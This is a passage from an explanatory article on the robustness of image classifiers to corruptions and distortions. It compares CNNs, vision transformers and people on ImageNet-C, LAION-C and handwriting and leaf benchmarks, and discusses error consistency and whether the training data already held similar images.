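| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 had a better mCE than AlexNet but a slightly worse relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had "barely changed" and that supposedly superhuman classifiers were "decidedly subhuman", although they did not test any people.

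Results for individual corruptions varied widely around the average. ResNet-50 lost 62% as much accuracy as AlexNet did on brightened photographs and 79% as much in fog, but 132% as much under JPEG compression and 146% as much under elastic distortion.

The last four rows of the table also show that the stagnation was already ending in 2019. DenseNets and ResNeXts, which combine features from more layers or parallel branches, improved on both corruption scores, and the larger version of each did better than the smaller one. Size did not always help, since ResNet-50 had a slightly worse relative mCE than the smaller ResNet-18.

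### Early laboratory comparisons with people

*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) estimated the distortion strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. People tolerated more noise than AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16.

A year later, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) published a larger study, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, with 82,880 answers from twelve experiments, each with three to six people. Participants saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. Standard CNNs process an image in a single pass from the first layer to the last, while the brain also sends signals back to earlier stages if it has time. The short display was meant to make the comparison fair by limiting this feedback.

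The researchers compared people's answers with those of three networks, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better at low contrast and under two changes to the image's frequencies, and much better under noise, blur, rotation and several kinds of warping.

As the images got worse, the networks also increasingly favoured a few of the 16 categories, while people still spread their answers fairly evenly across them. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle.

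Geirhos and colleagues point out that their participants had never encountered many of these exact distortions, so people's advantage could not come from practice on them. The researchers then trained networks on distorted photographs. These networks beat people on the distortions used in training, but the skill did not carry over to other distortions. One network trained with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than guessing when each pixel instead changed by a random amount.

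### The LAION-C test

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, repeated the comparison with 58 newer vision models and six new distortions:

- Mosaic replaces each small tile of the photograph with another picture of similar average colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the photograph as short, slightly bent strokes.
- Glitched moves strips of the photograph sideways and shifts its colour channels apart.
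- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14×14 grid.
- Geometric shapes covers the photograph with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs.

Each distortion has five strengths, ranging from nearly harmless to so severe that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer did no better than chance. With 273 photographs in each of 16 categories, this makes 131,040 test images.

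For the human comparison, 19 students each classified 600 images, 11,400 in total. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each image, over ten times as long as in the 2018 study, and two more seconds to choose a category. They practised on other distortions first and earned a bonus for high accuracy.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths. Random guessing would score about 6%. EVA-G and ViT-H are large vision transformers, and ConvNeXt-XXL is a very large CNN.

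| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | ViT-H | ConvNeXt-XXL | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 45.2 | 53.0 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 51.2 | 53.4 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 71.8 | 20.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 88.2 | 77.4 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 52.2 | 21.2 |
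| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 20.8 | 7.0 |
| Mean | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 57.3 | 54.8 | 19.9 |

The paper lists separate scores for 16 of the vision models. Seven of them beat the average person and four beat the best-person mean. Two older vision-language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a subset of the images.

The best-person mean combines the top scores of at least three people, because each student worked on only two distortions. Only about six people saw each distortion, so a larger group might have included someone who scored higher.

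EVA-G's lead comes entirely from the last three distortions, where it averages 77.2% and the best people average 46.5%. On the first three, the best people average 64.0% and EVA-G averages 57.7%. A related model, EVA02-L, nearly matches the best people on these three, with 63.3%. A benchmark with more mosaics and fewer stickers could therefore have put people ahead.

At full strength, the stickers and shapes cover over 90% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that some models then infer the category from the remaining background, such as water around a boat. Such answers would count as correct even if the model had not recognised the object. This explanation is less convincing for the checkerboard, which does not cover any of the object.

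### Different mistakes at similar accuracy

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on different images. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and pₑ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose a person is right on 50% of the images and a model on 60%. By chance, both would be right on 30% and both wrong on 20%, so pₑ is 0.5. If they are both right or both wrong on 65% of the images, κ is 0.3. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

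The κ between models and people never rose much above 0.4, about the same range as for older models. Li and colleagues conclude that the models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like. However, only one person classified each image, so the study could not measure how well people agree with one another, which makes it hard to tell whether 0.4 is low.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) provide such a baseline for an older set of distorted photographs, with four people per condition. They ranked 65 combinations of distortion and strength by how much each lowered human accuracy, and excluded the hardest group, where people were only guessing. In the rest, people's errors generally matched other people's more closely than any model's did, and no model came close to the human level overall.

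CNNs made more human-like errors than vision transformers under mild distortion, but less human-like errors under severe distortion. Under strong blur and noise, the error consistency (κ) between CNNs and people was close to zero. Models trained on images with captions were the most human-like overall. A single κ for all five strengths, as in LAION-C, can hide reversals like the one between CNNs and transformers.

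### The dispute over training-data exposure

LAION, which gave the benchmark its name, is a collection of captioned images from the web, with about 400 million image-caption pairs in one version and about two billion in another. Li and colleagues easily found noisy, blurred and otherwise degraded images in LAION that resemble those in ImageNet-C. A model trained on LAION may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it has already trained on similar images, just as Conv1 scored well on fog after training on foggy digits.

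The researchers answer this objection with LAION-C itself, whose distortions they designed to be too artificial to occur often on the web. The best models still matched or beat people on it. This answer depends on how unfamiliar the distortions are, and they offer two measurements of that.

The first is difficulty. Models that score almost equally well on ImageNet-C differ widely on LAION-C, and most do much worse. But even a familiar distortion can make an image difficult by destroying information.

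The second is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall distribution of features in two image collections. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C is less typical of the web. LAION could still contain some similar pictures, though, and Mintun and colleagues' experiments suggest that a few can be enough. Li and colleagues describe the glitch effect as artistic and based it on public code, so the web may well contain pictures like it.

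Training ViT-H on photographs with the six distortions raised its mean accuracy from 57% to 88%. Accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51% to 94%, and on stickers from 25% to 67%. This training was meant to check that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify them. The large gains also suggest that ViT-H had little earlier training on these distortions, since otherwise the extra training would probably have helped less.

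Two experiments tested exposure more directly by removing images from the training data, though they studied artistic style, not corruption. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings. From about 201 million training images, they removed the 8.3 million that resembled the test drawings more closely than anything in ImageNet does, then trained CLIP from scratch on the rest. Its accuracy on the drawings was 44.8%, compared with 50.2% without the removal. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to reach about 14%.

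This suggests that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage, but many less similar drawings remained in the training data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images in one of the earlier study's training sets, about 12 million, were still drawings, paintings or similar renditions, even though the set excluded close matches to six test sets. CLIP did much worse on renditions when they trained it only on 57 million natural photographs. They conclude that web-scale training creates only an "illusion" of generalisation to new kinds of image.

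The two results are compatible because CLIP did not need near-copies of the test drawings but benefited greatly from training on other drawings. If corruptions work the same way, a model could do well on ImageNet-C's blur after training on ordinary blurry snapshots. Neither study tested this, which would require training a model on web images with the noisy, blurred and foggy ones removed. Until someone does, a web-trained model's high score on ImageNet-C is weak evidence that it can handle unfamiliar corruptions, weaker than a high score on LAION-C.

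### Scale and architecture

It would be easy to read the LAION-C results as a victory of transformers over CNNs, because EVA-G leads and ResNet-50 does badly. But the models also differ greatly in size and training data, as these examples show:

| Model | Type | Main training data | Mean accuracy on LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H | Transformer | LAION, two billion images | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | CNN | LAION, two billion images | 54.8% |
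| ViT-B, 16-pixel patches | Transformer | ImageNet-21k | 47.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | LAION, two billion images | 42.3% |
| ViT-B, 32-pixel patches | Transformer | LAION, two billion images | 36.4% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | CNN | ImageNet | 33.2% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | ImageNet | 19.9% |

The largest CNN almost equals the best-person mean of 55.2% and scores only 2.5 points below a transformer trained on the same web images. Among the smaller models trained on LAION, the CNN scores higher than the transformer. The 35-point gap between ConvNeXt-XXL and ResNet-50 is much larger than either difference between a CNN and a transformer, so using convolution does not in itself limit a model to ResNet-50's level.

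Web-scale data does not fully explain the results either. The ViT-B with 16-pixel patches, trained on ImageNet-21k (an extended version of ImageNet), beat both base-sized models trained on LAION and matched the average person.

Scale has not similarly improved stability under one-pixel shifts. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP were no more stable under these shifts than a large ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet.

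### Uneven results in handwriting recognition

Many practical systems use much smaller networks. *uTHCD-C*, the Tamil handwriting benchmark, tested nine architectures on 156 character classes. All nine were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on clean characters with the same settings. The mCE uses VGG16 as the baseline, with a score of 1 instead of 100. The noise column gives accuracy under random noise with a standard deviation of 30 on a 0–255 pixel scale, where 255 is white. The contrast column averages over five levels of reduced contrast.

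| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | mCE | Accuracy under noise | Accuracy at low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 27.9 | 97.8% | 0.75 | 97.8% | 61.5% |
| Swin (a transformer) | 27.6 | 97.6% | 0.83 | 97.6% | 65.9% |
| EfficientNet | 4.2 | 97.8% | 0.91 | 84.7% | 96.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 5.7 | 96.3% | 0.98 | 94.7% | 76.8% |
| VGG16 | 134.9 | 97.0% | 1.00 | 96.4% | 77.2% |
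| SqueezeNet | 0.8 | 95.7% | 1.10 | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| RegNet | 5.2 | 97.7% | 1.25 | 68.4% | 79.4% |
| ShuffleNet | 0.5 | 97.3% | 1.55 | 11.2% | 81.1% |
| MnasNet | 1.1 | 97.1% | 1.85 | 0.7% | 80.9% |

MnasNet classifies 97.1% of clean characters correctly but does no better than chance under noise that hardly affects ConvNeXt. Its clean accuracy, which is slightly higher than VGG16's, does not indicate this weakness.

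Small size alone does not explain poor robustness. SqueezeNet has fewer weights than MnasNet and is less accurate on clean characters, but it loses less than one percentage point under the same noise. VGG16 is by far the largest network but ranks only fifth. ConvNeXt has the best mCE but the lowest accuracy at low contrast, so it would be a poor choice for faded documents.

When the test used only writers absent from the training data, MnasNet's average mCE rose to 2.65, while ConvNeXt's was 0.81. The ranking at the top and bottom therefore does not depend on familiar handwriting.

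Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Nepali, provides an even sharper contrast. Thapa and Karki (2026), in *Barnamala*, compared their own small CNN with MallaNet, a CNN with almost 16 times as many weights. On 13,800 clean test characters, Barnamala made 34 errors in its best training run and MallaNet made 40, a difference too small to be meaningful. Their accuracy on corrupted characters, averaged over five severities, was very different:

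| Test images | Barnamala | MallaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 54.7% | 66.9% |
| Blur | 97.0% | 37.6% |
| Low contrast | 75.5% | 11.5% |

Barnamala loses little accuracy under blur but almost half under noise, and MallaNet does better under noise. Barnamala's higher average, 75.7% against 38.7%, therefore depends on which corruptions the test includes. Without further training, Barnamala scored 78.9% on Nepali characters from another collection and MallaNet scored 24.0%.

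Thapa and Karki suggest that MallaNet's final layers amplify blur and that its fixed scaling of pixel values makes it sensitive to contrast, but they did not test either explanation. They rebuilt MallaNet from its published description and trained it once, so the original might behave differently on corrupted characters.

### Why a ranking does not identify a cause

The models in most surveys differ in several ways at once, as do those compared under one-pixel shifts, so a ranking cannot show which difference matters. *uTHCD-C* partly avoids this problem by training all nine networks with the same settings, but their architectures still differ in many ways, and those settings may suit some networks better than others.

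In *From Code to Field*, de Andrade, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) tested five CNNs on mango-leaf photographs under 19 corruptions. A small network designed for mango leaves had the lowest mCE. The researchers suggest that small, specialised models may be more suitable for field use, which seems to contradict the poor results of ShuffleNet and MnasNet on Tamil characters.

The larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 were only 67% and 68% accurate on clean leaves, compared with 97% for the small network and 95% for VGG16. The two ResNets were evidently poorly trained, so comparing them with the small network cannot show that small size makes a network more robust.

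*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness, including its use of captions and its training method, by varying each while holding the others fixed. Only changes to the training data made a large difference. The test sets contained new photographs, sketches and other renditions, and objects in unusual positions, so the result may not apply to noise, blur or fog.
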